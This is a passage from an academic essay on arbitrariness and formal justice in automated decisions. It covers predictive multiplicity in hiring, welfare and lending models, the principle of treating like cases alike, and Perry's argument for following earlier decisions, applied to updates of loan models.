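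The definition would apply to the employer if it knew of a better method and ignored it. Cooper and colleagues found that combining many models tends to reduce errors. An employer that knows this and could combine its models cheaply serves its own aims badly by relying on just one. Its method is then arbitrary, but that gives Juan no complaint, because the employer doesn't owe him efficiency. So anyone who thinks Juan does have a complaint must reject Creel and Hellman's account of what the complaint is. He may object that the employer imposed a serious loss on him without a reason that concerns him, whether or not it serves its own aims well.

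### The case for a duty to justify decisions

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, defend a duty of this kind. They point out that organizations rarely leave hiring, lending or admissions to one person's judgment, and instead use rules and procedures, partly to protect people from the whims of individual staff. A model that makes such decisions replaces a bureaucracy, so it should meet a bureaucracy's standards, which include giving reasons. Bureaucracies have to give reasons because human minds are hard to understand, so that difficulty does not excuse a model's unexplained decisions.

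They recognize two kinds of arbitrariness. A decision-maker may apply its rules inconsistently, or it may consistently apply a rule that has no good basis, like a coach who picks runners by the color of their sneakers. Few people would accept a lender that decided by sneaker color or by flipping a coin. Barocas and colleagues explain this objection in terms of respect. A decision-maker owes a justification to anyone for whom its decision has serious consequences, and the chance to apply elsewhere does little to weaken that duty. The duty is weaker when little is at stake. For example, a bank can choose its fraud detection model mainly by cost because American law generally limits a cardholder's loss to $50.

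This seems to explain better why people object to a careless lender, since an applicant refused a mortgage because of their sneakers is not upset about the bank's lost profits. But Barocas and colleagues mostly ask decision-makers to justify their schemes, and the employer in Juan's case can do that because it has a reasonable aim, has tested its model, and knows of no better one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) supports this focus on schemes, suggesting that people should evaluate and justify policies rather than single actions. On that view, Juan and the nine successful candidates all receive the same adequate justification.

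A scheme can fail this test if its predictions are too poor, even when no better ones are available. Barocas and colleagues report that a typical deployed model may score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a child protection agency separates a family because of a false prediction, the family will take little comfort in knowing that no other model would have been more accurate overall. Barocas and colleagues ask how accurate a model must be before anyone may use it for such decisions, and say the question has no easy answer.

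Cooper and colleagues want each decision to be justified. They trained 100 models on different samples of the COMPAS data and compared their predictions for two people. All 100 agreed about one person, but they split about evenly over whether the other would reoffend. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the learning process is too uncertain to justify either prediction about that person. Lockfisch and colleagues make a similar argument about medical models, saying that an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models weakens the justification for the chosen model's predictions.

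Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, turn this into a legal argument. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report how well the systems perform for specific persons as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if good models give conflicting predictions about someone, none of them can predict reliably for that person. They recommend that providers retrain their models, measure how much the predictions conflict in individual cases, and give the results to the organizations that use the system. A provider does not know in advance who will apply for a loan, for example, so it would probably have to supply the extra models or a way of estimating the conflict for new applicants.

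Agreement between models does not justify a decision either. Creel and Hellman imagine a dataset in which the few people who attended Williams College all happened to default. Models trained on it may all refuse Williams graduates because of this coincidence, and retraining them on the same records would not change that. Checking whether a decision flips on retraining would therefore not reveal the problem here, though it does in Tom's case.

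If neither prediction is justified, the bank still has to decide, and what it should do depends on which side bears the burden of proof. A court may not imprison someone just because it can't tell whether they are guilty, but a bank may reasonably refuse to lend when it can't tell whether someone will repay. So the bank could tell Tom that it refused him because the evidence about him is unclear and it lends only when the evidence is clear. But it can say this honestly only if it refuses everyone on whom its good models disagree. A bank that uses a single model accepts about half of these people, so the unclear evidence doesn't explain why it refused Tom and not them.

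### An employer, a welfare office and a court

The complaint is weakest against a single private employer. Job seekers usually apply to several companies, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest that some arbitrariness in hiring may be acceptable. American law generally leaves companies free to make badly reasoned decisions, as long as they do not discriminate. In theory, competitors with better methods will drive companies that decide badly out of business. If Juan can apply to other employers whose models make different mistakes, losing one interview is probably not an injustice.

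A welfare office differs from a company because a claimant has nowhere else to apply. Barocas and colleagues say this is why the law often requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions. A more basic difference is that a company pursues its own profit, while the office's task is to help the people whom the law entitles to help. So even if nobody owes others the efficient pursuit of their own aims, the office owes claimants a method that finds those who qualify.

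Consistency alone does not fulfil this duty. Barocas and colleagues describe software that assessed whether ill people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. In response to a question about foot problems, an assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. The software applied the same rules to everyone, but that did not help someone whose situation the form did not cover. If two equally accurate models disagree about a claimant, the office's data may not be enough to settle the case. Since the claimant either meets the legal conditions or doesn't, the office should examine the facts more closely before it refuses.

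Courts have the strongest duty to avoid arbitrary decisions, because they can take away a person's liberty. Ganesh and colleagues repeat an analogy in which a judge decides cases by flipping a coin, and suggest that a developer's arbitrary choices can have the same effect. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) also connects randomness in training with due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure.

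But a model usually influences a court indirectly. In Catalonia, the prison tool that Singh and Castillo studied sorts inmates into low, medium and high risk. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff use the result in their evaluations, and judges consider those evaluations when deciding on parole. If a judge has good independent reasons to refuse parole, the risk level may make no difference. But if an inmate would have been released at a lower risk level, and an equally accurate model would have assigned that level, the inmate stays in prison because of a developer's choice. That inmate has a much stronger complaint than Juan, since the state owes them accuracy and no other court will consider the same request afresh.

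### Unequal exposure under Canadian employment law

Even if nobody has a general right to non-arbitrary decisions, it may be wrong to expose one group to more arbitrariness than another. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that doing so can amount to discrimination under Canadian employment law. They imagine an employer in Ontario whose developers build two hiring models with equal accuracy and equal results for each ethnic group. The models recommend the same candidates from the majority but different candidates from one minority. The employer knows this and picks one model, and a rejected minority candidate sues.

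Canadian courts would apply a test from *Moore v. British Columbia*, a Supreme Court case of 2012. It requires the candidate to show three things:

1. They have a characteristic that the law protects, which in this case is race.
2. They suffered an adverse impact.
3. The protected characteristic was a factor in that impact.

Adverse impact is the hardest to show, because minority candidates are as likely to get a recommendation as they would be if the models agreed about them. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues rely on an earlier Supreme Court case, *Andrews*, which defines discrimination partly as imposing burdens on one group that others do not bear. They argue that unpredictability is such a burden. Majority candidates can work out which jobs are worth applying for and what would improve their chances. A minority candidate may learn that they need more experience, spend years gaining it,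 and then find that an updated model favors people with a different degree. If the court accepts this argument, the employer can still try to justify the disparity under a separate test.

The researchers used a survey of people on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, to show that group membership affects arbitrariness. The survey gave them 2,779 applications to Canadian companies. They trained sets of 20 small neural networks, varying the information about applicants, the training settings and the seed. Varying only the seed produced less disagreement than varying all three. Disagreement rose when they also required similar accuracy between groups, even though this is a stricter condition. Predictions were less consistent for applicants recorded as women.

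This evidence does not match the imagined lawsuit. The researchers write that their study shows greater arbitrariness for racial minorities, but they compared groups by perceived gender. Other data give no general rule about which groups face more disagreement. Cooper and colleagues rarely found systematic differences between groups, and in their census data, men received the less consistent predictions. Marx and colleagues, however, found a large racial gap in predictions of violent crime. A court would therefore need measurements for the employer's own models and candidates.

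It is also debatable whether unpredictability always leaves people worse off. Suppose every model recommends the same half of the majority candidates, while each minority candidate is recommended by half of the models. If five employers train models independently, half of the majority candidates get no recommendations, compared with only one in 32 of the minority candidates. Both groups average 2.5 recommendations. Minority candidates find it harder to plan, but they are much less likely to end up with nothing. If all five employers use the same model, minority candidates lose this advantage but still find it hard to plan, so the argument that they are discriminated against is stronger.

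The argument is compatible with Creel and Hellman, who accept that a practice can be wrong because it burdens a protected group, whether or not it is arbitrary. The difficulty for the argument is in saying what the employer should have done. The good models disagree with each other more about minority candidates, and choosing a different one of them would not have changed that. The employer would have had to collect better data about these candidates, combine several models, or have a person review the cases in which the models disagreed.

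## Treating like cases alike

The rejected candidate in Ontario sued as a member of a legally protected group. Anyone can make the simpler complaint that somebody just like them got a better decision. This complaint appeals to formal justice, the requirement to treat like cases alike, whatever rule is in force.

### One principle, two demands

People usually trace the principle to Aristotle, who wrote that injustice arises when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. *Constitutional Law and Equality* notes that he was mainly concerned with proportion. If one partner puts twice as much money into a business as the other, splitting the profit equally would be unfair. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a study of equality before the law, doubts that the modern principle comes from Aristotle, because the passage scholars usually cite seems to be about distributing goods according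 to what people deserve.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the principle its standard modern form in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart divided justice into a constant part, the precept "Treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the criterion for deciding which cases are alike for a given purpose. Income is relevant when a bank decides whether to lend money, for example, but not when a court hears witnesses.

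The principle can make two demands. Consistent application requires an institution to apply the same rule to everyone it judges. Relevant classification requires the rule itself to sort people by differences that matter for its purpose. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* uses race to illustrate the distinction. South Africa under apartheid wrote racial distinctions into its laws, so judges could have applied them with perfect consistency and still treated like people differently. A judge who lets prejudice affect how she applies a racially neutral law violates consistent application. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that consistent application had hardly anything to do with equality, since it only requires officials to follow the law, just or unjust.

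A loan model with fixed weights satisfies consistent application because it applies the same rule to every applicant, so, as Creel and Hellman argue, applicants can't complain that the bank decided case by case. But the model can fail relevant classification. Suppose it lowers an applicant's score for each change of address, because frequent movers have defaulted more in the past. A nurse who moved three times for better jobs loses as many points as a tenant who was evicted three times. The model treats them alike, although they differ in a way that matters for repayment.

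If the bank uses one model at some branches and an equally accurate one at others, two people with identical files can get opposite decisions, because the bank as a whole isn't applying a single rule even though each branch is. A language model that chooses its words at random can apply a rule inconsistently even when it is the only model in use. The GPT-4.1-mini judge, for example, sometimes reversed its verdict on the same material.

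Most of the loan applicants discussed so far can't complain that their bank applied its rule inconsistently. The bank uses one model, and nobody with the same file got a loan from it. These applicants are comparing their refusal with how a model the bank never used would have treated them, but formal justice concerns how an institution treats different people. Two banks that use different models don't violate formal justice either, as long as each is free to set its own lending rule.

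These applicants have a better argument based on relevant classification. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* proposes that two cases are alike if the same decisions are permissible in both. In one of its examples, a court makes sentences 25 percent longer for everyone with a certain property. If the property is that they planned the crime, longer sentences may be permissible for them but not for other offenders, so the cases differ. If the property is that they have certain parents, the cases are alike and the extra time is unjust.

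Suppose a bank's equally accurate models disagree about some applicants. If the evidence permits the bank either to accept or to refuse each of them, then by this test they are all alike. Yet a single fixed model accepts some and refuses the rest, so it treats like applicants differently even though it applies the same formula to everyone.

### Is the principle empty?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle adds nothing to the rules we already have. "Alike" must mean alike in the respects that some moral or legal rule picks out. If it meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in any respect, everyone would have to get the same treatment. But that moral or legal rule already determines how to treat each person, so comparing people is unnecessary. If a bank's rule is to lend to everyone who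 earns more than $50,000 and has no debts, two such applicants should both get loans because each meets the conditions. Westen concluded that we should abandon the rhetoric of equality, which he thought also causes confusion and logical errors.

Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, replies that rules are empty in the same way. The American constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. To decide whether this protects someone who hangs an effigy of the governor, a court has to ask whether the act is more like a speech against the governor or more like hanging the governor. The words of the rule don't settle which resemblance matters, so a court can't apply the rule without judging which cases are alike. Burton thinks Westen's method must be wrong because it would banish rules as well as equality. The objection resembles Razeghi's point that a language model's written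 principles don't settle how they apply. It has less force for a loan model, whose formula turns each file into a score without anyone comparing cases.

*In Defense of Equality*, another reply to Westen, accepts that the principle is not enough by itself but holds that no other idea shows that treating people differently matters.

Kent Greenawalt answered Westen in 1983 with an example in which the principle seems to have some force of its own. Identical twins with the same background have each committed a burglary and are equally to blame. It is unclear whether probation or prison is the right punishment. One judge gives the first twin probation, but the second twin's judge thinks both deserve prison. Greenawalt argues that the second judge still has a reason to choose probation, simply because the twins are alike and the first one got it. Westen assumed that a rule that identifies people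 as alike also determines how to treat them, but here the law establishes that the twins are equally guilty and leaves their punishment open. Not everyone accepts that an earlier mistake can create such a reason. *Precedent and Fairness* (Perry, 2023) argues that fairness favors treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly.

Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, uses a case about two children, Emily and Andy, to test where the judge's reason comes from. A parent gives Emily chocolate cake after dinner, then regrets it because the cake is bad for her. Andy, who is equally entitled to dessert, asks for some. The parent may give in to keep the peace or to seem fair, and both reasons concern consequences. In a second version, the children eat at different times and neither can ever learn what the other got. Peters suspects that many people would still feel some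 reason to give Andy cake, but he argues that the only good reasons for equal treatment lie in its consequences. Greenawalt had answered that people treated worse than an equal often feel wronged even if the comparison leaves them no worse off, and that this feeling is not about consequences.

The feeling is common, but it doesn't prove that anyone has been unjust. The disagreement matters for loans because applicants rarely see each other's files. If Peters is right, a bank that secretly used two models would do little harm through the inconsistency itself, but if equal treatment matters in its own right, the bank would wrong applicants even if they never found out.

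Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?*, formalize the principle and show that it implies both Aristotle's principle of proportion and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles toward all its citizens. The principle is therefore not empty. But it also decides far more cases than we would want, in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable, so Johnson and Jordan doubt that it has a clear place in theories of politics or law. In an unpublished earlier version with the same title, Johnson (2018) called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" as a matter of theory.

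The maxim can easily be too strict, as a loan cutoff shows. Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts those with at least 60. Applicants with 60 and 59 points are almost exactly alike, yet they get opposite decisions. If the bank must treat nearly identical applicants alike, accepting the person with 60 points means also accepting the person with 59, then 58, and so on down to zero. The bank could comply only by accepting everyone, refusing everyone, or replacing the yes-or-no decision with a gradual one, such as an interest rate that rises as the score falls.

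### The two robbers

Most of this debate is about what the principle requires when a rule already gives an answer. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, asks what it requires of courts when the reasons leave a decision open. If reasons settle a case, they also settle every case like it, so judges who follow them will be consistent without a separate principle. Reasons can leave a decision open when a court has to pick a number or choose between values that nobody can rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection. The same can happen when a court has to apply a vague word, for example when deciding whether a teacher who exaggerates a troubled student's talents is being dishonest.

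Suppose that any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proportionate for a certain armed robbery, and that nothing favors one length over another within this range. One robber got 10 years. May another court give 12 to a robber whose case is the same in every relevant respect? The second robber couldn't say that 12 years is too much, and neither court would have made a mistake. But he would spend two more years in prison than the first robber, and he might well think this unfair.

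Marmor finds two grounds for giving him 10 years as well. The first is that people should be able to see that courts are impartial. If judges may ignore earlier sentences, a robber who gets 12 years can reasonably suspect that the judge was prejudiced against him, since nothing about the crime explains the extra two. Uniform sentences remove this suspicion. The second is that uniform sentences have symbolic value, because courts use them to publicly affirm that the law treats people as equals.

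Marmor thinks this reason is real but weak. Concerns about appearances are easy to outweigh, and society has judges partly because it wants them to use discretion. Published reasons and appeals may dispel suspicion just as well as uniformity does. Requiring uniformity would also do little to stop a judge who really is prejudiced, since that judge can always find some difference between the new case and the old one. Marmor makes an exception for cases where bias is a serious danger, such as racial prejudice, and where perhaps no precaution is excessive.

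The other ground is that people rely on earlier decisions. This argument is partly circular, because people can legitimately expect courts to follow earlier decisions only if courts usually do so. Arguably, courts should still create such expectations where predictability is valuable, as it is for taxpayers who need to calculate the cost of their plans in advance. But the law does not want people to plan robberies, so Marmor sees no benefit in telling robbers exactly how long they will serve, as long as every sentence is proportionate.

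Uniformity also has disadvantages. The effects of a ruling can take years or decades to appear, and courts that decide similar cases differently may learn which approach works better if somebody monitors the results. Federal systems already allow this to some extent, because courts in one region usually don't have to follow those in another. Uniformity also reduces plurality. People can reasonably care which of two values prevails even if nobody can rank them. Marmor compares this to choosing between the life of an academic and that of a merchant banker. Neither is better overall, but few people would let someone else choose for them at random. Courts that serve different populations may therefore have good reason to balance these values differently. Marmor deliberately leaves the general question open, but on his account the second robber has at most a weak claim to 10 years.

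### Two applicants with the same file

Suppose Nina and Omar submit identical loan applications to different branches of a bank. The branches use different but equally accurate models, and the one at Nina's branch accepts her while the one at Omar's refuses him. As with the robbers, the available reasons permit either decision, and the second person does worse than the first.

Both of Marmor's grounds for uniformity are stronger here than in sentencing. If the bank's staff could choose a model after seeing a file, they could favor their friends, and using one model for everyone would prevent this. The bank would give up little, because its formula does not need to allow for discretion. A fixed formula also rules out distinctions invented for one person, which a prejudiced judge can make in sentencing. Expectations also matter more for loans, which resemble taxes more than punishments because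 borrowing is lawful and people plan around it.

The case for plurality hardly applies to loans, since whether Omar will repay does not depend on anyone's values. It applies much better to language models. The choice between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor" is partly a choice between values, and people may be better off if they can pick from models that balance those values differently. The case for experiment applies somewhat to lending, because using both models lets the bank find out whether people whom only one model accepts repay their loans. But Omar bears the burden of that experiment, and he did not agree to it.

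Omar's case differs from the robbers' because the decision about him can be wrong. Both robbers received correct sentences, and by assumption no later discovery could show that 12 years was too long. But if Omar would have repaid, the bank was wrong to refuse him, and it would have been just as wrong to refuse him if it had also refused Nina.

Omar's complaint is therefore stronger than the robber's, which rests entirely on a comparison. Philosophers disagree about whether a comparison alone can make a deserved punishment unjust. In an example from *What's Wrong with Differential Punishment?*, 1,000 white drug offenders go free while ten black offenders go to prison. If justice only forbids punishing people more than they deserve, the ten have no complaint. Most people will think they have one, but race makes this example much worse than an arbitrary difference of two years. Omar doesn't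 need to settle this debate, because he can complain that the bank was wrong about him.

Treating Nina and Omar alike would not guarantee correct decisions either. Suppose Nina would repay and Omar would default. If the bank accepts both or refuses both, it is right about one of them. If it accepts only one, it is either right about both or wrong about both. If it picks that one at random, the expected number of mistakes is one, the same as under equal treatment, so consistency does not change the bank's expected accuracy here.

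Because the bank could be wrong about Omar, more evidence could also help it decide. It could ask for his rent records, which might show whether he is likely to repay. More evidence would not help a judge choose between 10 and 12 years, because we assumed that no fact favors either.

### What human inconsistency excuses

Defenders of inconsistent models may point out that human decision-makers are inconsistent too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured inconsistency among 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. At bail hearings for the more serious misdemeanors, these magistrates decide whether to release a defendant on a promise to return to court or to require a payment first. The data covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, and the magistrates accepted a promise in 17.5 percent of them.

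For each magistrate, the researchers built a Rashomon set of small decision trees that predicted the magistrate's decisions from recorded facts such as age, charge and earlier warrants. In about 18 percent of all decisions, every tree in the magistrate's set made the wrong prediction. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases. Every one involved an error on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been.

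Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplained cases and found that a simple tree could reproduce at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result overstates how rule-bound the magistrates are, because the removed cases were the ones the trees could not predict. Before the removal, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60 to 99 percent across magistrates.

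To measure consistency, the researchers matched cases with similar ones decided by the same magistrate and by a different one. Decisions by the same magistrate agreed about 76 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for two different magistrates. The researchers call 55 percent close to random guessing, but most defendants had to pay, so even unrelated decisions would often match. If every magistrate accepted a promise in 17.5 percent of cases, two decisions picked at random would agree about 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71). Removing the unexplained cases may have changed the 17.5 percent figure, but by this standard 76 percent is not very consistent. The figure of 55 percent suggests that some magistrates accept a promise far more often than others.

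The matched cases were similar but not identical, so some of the different decisions probably had good reasons. But imperfect matching affects both figures, so it doesn't easily explain why agreement fell by about 21 percentage points when the magistrate changed. The trees for two of the magistrates predicted opposite decisions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Many of the magistrates are thus a little like fixed models, and the court is like a bank that uses 21 models side by side, because the rule applied to a defendant depends on who hears the case.

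Replacing all 21 magistrates with one fixed model would therefore make the court more consistent, though Manchanda and colleagues do not recommend it. The model might also be worse at distinguishing cases that differ in relevant ways. If it used only the recorded facts, it would treat two assaults with the same charge alike, even if one was far more violent. A magistrate who hears the details can tell them apart, so some of what looks like human inconsistency is attention to differences that matter.

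Lawmakers have not accepted human inconsistency as normal either. *Equality Versus Discretion in Sentencing*, by Nagel, then a member of the US Sentencing Commission, describes federal sentencing before Congress reformed it. Bank robbers with similar criminal histories served terms that differed by as much as fifteen years, a much wider gap than that between Marmor's robbers. Some judges systematically treated Black and Hispanic defendants more harshly, and their discretion hid it. Congress spent ten years working on these and related problems. If inconsistency among judges was a wrong that needed correcting, a bank can't excuse its own inconsistency by showing that judges are just as inconsistent.

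The fact that people are less consistent than a model may be a good reason to adopt the model, but it doesn't excuse arbitrariness that the model's owner could easily detect or remove. A bank that has trained 20 equally accurate models can find out in seconds how many of them would refuse Omar, whereas a magistrate in a busy court has no practical way to learn how 20 equally competent colleagues would decide the same case.

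## When a later decision may depart from an earlier one

In 1978 someone murdered a thirteen-year-old boy, Carl Bridgewater, during a burglary at a farm in the English West Midlands. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey got life sentences for the murder. Eighteen years later they went free after it came out that the police had fabricated evidence. British law entitled them to compensation and required an independent assessor to consider each man's other convictions when setting the amount. Sir David Calcutt assessed Robinson's claim and deducted 10 percent for his long criminal record. Lord Brennan later assessed Hickey's claim and deducted 25 percent, although Hickey's record was neither longer nor worse.

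Hickey's complaint resembles Omar's. One branch of a bank refused Omar, while another accepted Nina, whose file was identical. But the two assessors in Hickey's case decided one after the other, as successive versions of a model do, so the second could have followed the first.

### Why the English courts let both deductions stand

Hickey challenged his deduction in *O'Brien v Independent Assessor* and lost at every level. Perry (2023) sets out the courts' reasons in *Consistency in Administrative Law*. The trial judge thought it beyond dispute that a single assessor would not have made such different deductions, but found nothing unreasonable in a 25 percent deduction taken by itself. Lord Brennan disagreed with the earlier figure, and the law allowed him to act on his own view.

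The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, agreed in 2007. Lord Bingham accepted that officials should generally be consistent, but said the assessor's task was to award each man what he deserved. In his opinion, an assessor who thought an earlier award was mistaken and too generous was not even entitled to follow it.

In *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), the UK Supreme Court took a similar view of equal treatment in general. A competition regulator had settled with several companies, which admitted breaking the law in return for lower fines. The regulator assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if any other company appealed successfully. Six companies did, and the regulator repaid TM Retail's fine. It refused to repay Gallaher and another company, which had also settled and not appealed but had no such assurance.

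The Court of Appeal held that the regulator had to treat all the companies equally unless it could justify the difference. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, ruling that British administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment. Consistency is desirable but not an absolute rule. Inconsistency generally matters as a possible sign of irrationality, according to the summary of the judgment in *Administrative Law Principles* (Goudie, 2018). In practice, according to Carter in *Public and regulatory*, a public body needs a valid reason to treat like cases differently, but it judges for itself whether its reason is valid, and courts check only that this judgment is rational.

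The assurance to TM Retail had been a mistake. Lord Briggs added that when an authority can avoid repeating a mistake only by treating parties somewhat unequally, it is up to the authority whether to repeat it.

In Hickey's case, the two assessors disagreed about whether 10 percent was a mistake, and nothing suggested that the second, Lord Brennan, was the better judge. Lord Bingham's argument explains why Lord Brennan should not have followed a wrong decision, but not why he should have trusted his own opinion over that of an equally qualified colleague.

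### From fairness to following

Perry fills this gap with an argument that begins with three versions of the principle that like cases should be treated alike.

The strong principle can't be right, because it would require officials to repeat earlier errors. It holds that once an official has decided a case one way, fairness gives a decisive reason to decide later like cases the same way. If Sir David was wrong to deduct only 10 percent, the principle would require Lord Brennan to make the same error.

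Under the moderate principle, fairness gives some reason to decide the later case the same way, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Perry rejects this version too. The state imprisoned Robinson although he was innocent, but that gives it no reason at all to imprison Hickey, who was equally innocent.

The weak principle applies only if the earlier decision was correct. Suppose two people submit identical visa applications, and the immigration officer should reject both. The officer rejects the first but grants the second. The first applicant can't say that the rejection was wrong, but can still object that someone with an identical application was treated better. The weak principle accounts for this objection without requiring an official to repeat a mistake.

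The principle only tells officials to repeat decisions that were correct anyway, but it can still change what they should do when they don't know which decision is correct, as is often the case. Suppose two officials disagree about a case and are equally likely to be right. If the later official follows the earlier decision and it was right, the result is both correct and fair. If the later official departs from it and is right to do so, the result is correct, but there is no gain in fairness, because the earlier decision was a mistake that nobody should have copied. Both choices are equally likely to be correct, but only following can also bring fairness. Perry compares this to choosing between two pinball machines with the same odds of winning, where one gives two free turns for a win and the other gives one.

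In symbols, let C be the value of a correct decision and F the extra value of a fair one. Let p₁ be the chance that the earlier official is right and p₂ the chance that the later one is. Then

value of following = p₁ × (C + F)

value of departing = p₂ × C.

If p₁ and p₂ are equal, following the earlier decision is better whenever F is greater than zero. Perry concludes that an official should follow an earlier official's decision in a like case unless the later official is more likely to be right. The later official's firm belief that the earlier decision was wrong does not show this, since the earlier official may have believed the opposite just as firmly.

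One official is generally more likely to be right than another only if he or she has better evidence or is better at evaluating it. Sir David and Lord Brennan had both been distinguished barristers and had chaired the barristers' professional body, and they had the same information about the murder and the men's records. Perry therefore thinks Lord Brennan should have deducted 10 percent. He also suggests, more tentatively, that courts should enforce the rule. Hickey would have to show that a like case had gone better for someone else, and the assessor's office would then have to show that Lord Brennan was the more reliable judge. If there was no evidence either way, Hickey would win.

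The argument requires F to be greater than zero, but not large. People like Peters, who think equal treatment is valuable only for its consequences, might deny that F is greater than zero in some cases. Someone who thinks the weak principle is probably false still has a reason to follow the earlier decision in a perfect tie, because doing so loses no accuracy and might be fairer. Likewise, Perry's argument favors 10 years for Marmor's second robber, for whom 10 and 12 years are both correct sentences, even if the reason for uniformity is as weak as Marmor believes. In practice, though, other considerations, such as the effort of looking up earlier decisions, usually favor one side at least slightly, and a very small F would not outweigh them.

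### Doubts about precedent

Courts often follow earlier decisions that they consider wrong. Lawyers often defend this practice, called precedent, by saying that like cases should be treated alike. *Formal Justice and Judicial Precedent* (Lyons, 1985) challenges this defense. If the defense worked, it would give some justification, though not an overwhelming one, for following every precedent, however regrettable, which is close to Perry's moderate principle. Lyons does not deny that precedent can be justified in some other way.

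Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, objects that two courts seldom face exactly the same question, so a court that follows precedent usually has to ignore differences, including relevant ones. Schauer's example is Justice Potter Stewart, who disagreed with a Supreme Court decision protecting contraception but later accepted it as a reason to protect abortion. Stewart treated the two issues as the same for the sake of precedent, though they plainly differ. A pass/fail grading system likewise gives an excellent student and a barely adequate one the same grade. Schauer thinks the real reasons to follow precedent are stability, predictability and coherence, which can justify treating even unlike cases alike.

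Perry's argument avoids the objection from Lyons, because it gives no reason to repeat a decision known to be wrong. Schauer's objection is harder to avoid. Perry counts two cases as alike if they share a fact pattern, and someone has to decide which facts belong to the pattern. A computer can check whether two loan files match, but if the files record income to the dollar, almost no two will match exactly. A bank that wants to follow its earlier decisions has to decide how much difference in income to ignore, and if it ignores small differences repeatedly, it faces the problem of the applicants with 60 and 59 points.

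### Applying the rule to model updates

Perry's rule concerns human officials, so applying it to software extends it. The old version of a model takes the place of the earlier official, and the new version takes the place of the later one. In one respect the rule suits models better than people, because a bank can run both versions on past applicants and count how often each is right, while nobody could measure whether Sir David or Lord Brennan was right more often.

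Suppose the two versions are equally accurate but disagree about 80 of 1,000 past applicants, and each is correct on 40 of those 80. Under Perry's rule, if the old version accepted someone, the bank should also accept the next applicant with a matching file, even if the new version would refuse them. An update that only retrains the model with a new seed would then not change the decision for anyone whose case matches an earlier one.

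The bank's actual update corrects 50 mistakes and causes 30 negative flips, so the new version is right in 50 of 80 disagreements, or 62.5 percent. Because the new version is more likely to be right, the bank may depart from the old decision. Under the formula, following the old version is worth 0.375 × (C + F) and departing from it is worth 0.625 × C, so following is still better if F is more than two-thirds of C. But few people would value equal treatment between two borrowers almost as highly as getting the decision right, so the formula will rarely change the answer in lending.

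The bank also has to be reasonably sure that the new version is better. With 50 successes in 80 disagreements, the new version is probably right in between about 52 and 72 percent of such cases. If it had only 42 successes, the bank would have little reason to think it better, since a fair coin lands heads at least 42 times in 80 tosses more than a third of the time. Under Perry's burden of proof, the bank would then have to keep the old decisions.

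Two differences between officials and loan models complicate the extension. First, the right answer may not be the same for two people with the same file. Perry assumes that if 10 percent was correct for Robinson, it was also correct for Hickey, but one loan applicant may repay while another with an identical file defaults. An earlier loan decision has to count as correct if it was right for people with that file in general, whatever happened to the individual. The 62.5 percent rate measures this only indirectly because it counts individual outcomes. If the new version correctly predicts the outcome for five in eight people with each disputed file, it has the better rule for every one of these files but is still wrong about three in eight people.

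The second difference is that a model can make a prediction about someone the bank has never considered. The weak principle compares a case with an earlier one that the institution actually decided. If an applicant's file resembles no earlier file, nobody like them has received a better decision, so the bank has no reason of fairness to check what the old version would have predicted. Perry's rule therefore protects fewer people than preserving all the old version's predictions would.

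### Groups, old harms and repeat applicants

An average rate of 62.5 percent can hide differences between groups. Suppose the bank's 80 disagreements divide as follows.

| Applicants | Mistakes corrected | Negative flips | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Countryside | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |

The new version appears more reliable for city applicants and less reliable for country applicants. Under a literal reading of Perry's rule, the bank would use the new version for city applicants and follow old decisions for country applicants. But 20 cases are very few. If the two versions were equally good for country applicants, a result this bad for the new one would still occur about a quarter of the time. A bank that divides its applicants into enough groups will almost always find some for which the old version seems better by chance.

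Even with firm evidence, choosing a model by group creates a new inconsistency, because two people who differ only in where they live would face different rules. If the groups were defined by race or sex, the bank might also be discriminating illegally. The bank would do better to find out why the new version fails for rural applicants and fix the problem before launch. Until then, rural applicants have a good objection to the update, since it does not bring them the improvement that justifies it.

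Following an old decision can also repeat a harm. Suppose the old version refused taxi drivers with irregular incomes, and credit records later show that most of them borrowed elsewhere and repaid. The refusals were mistakes, so the weak principle gives no reason to refuse the next driver. The choice is harder when the bank has no such evidence and the two versions are equally accurate. Under Perry's rule, the bank must then keep refusing taxi drivers because, if the earlier refusals were right, accepting the next driver would be unfair to those it refused before.

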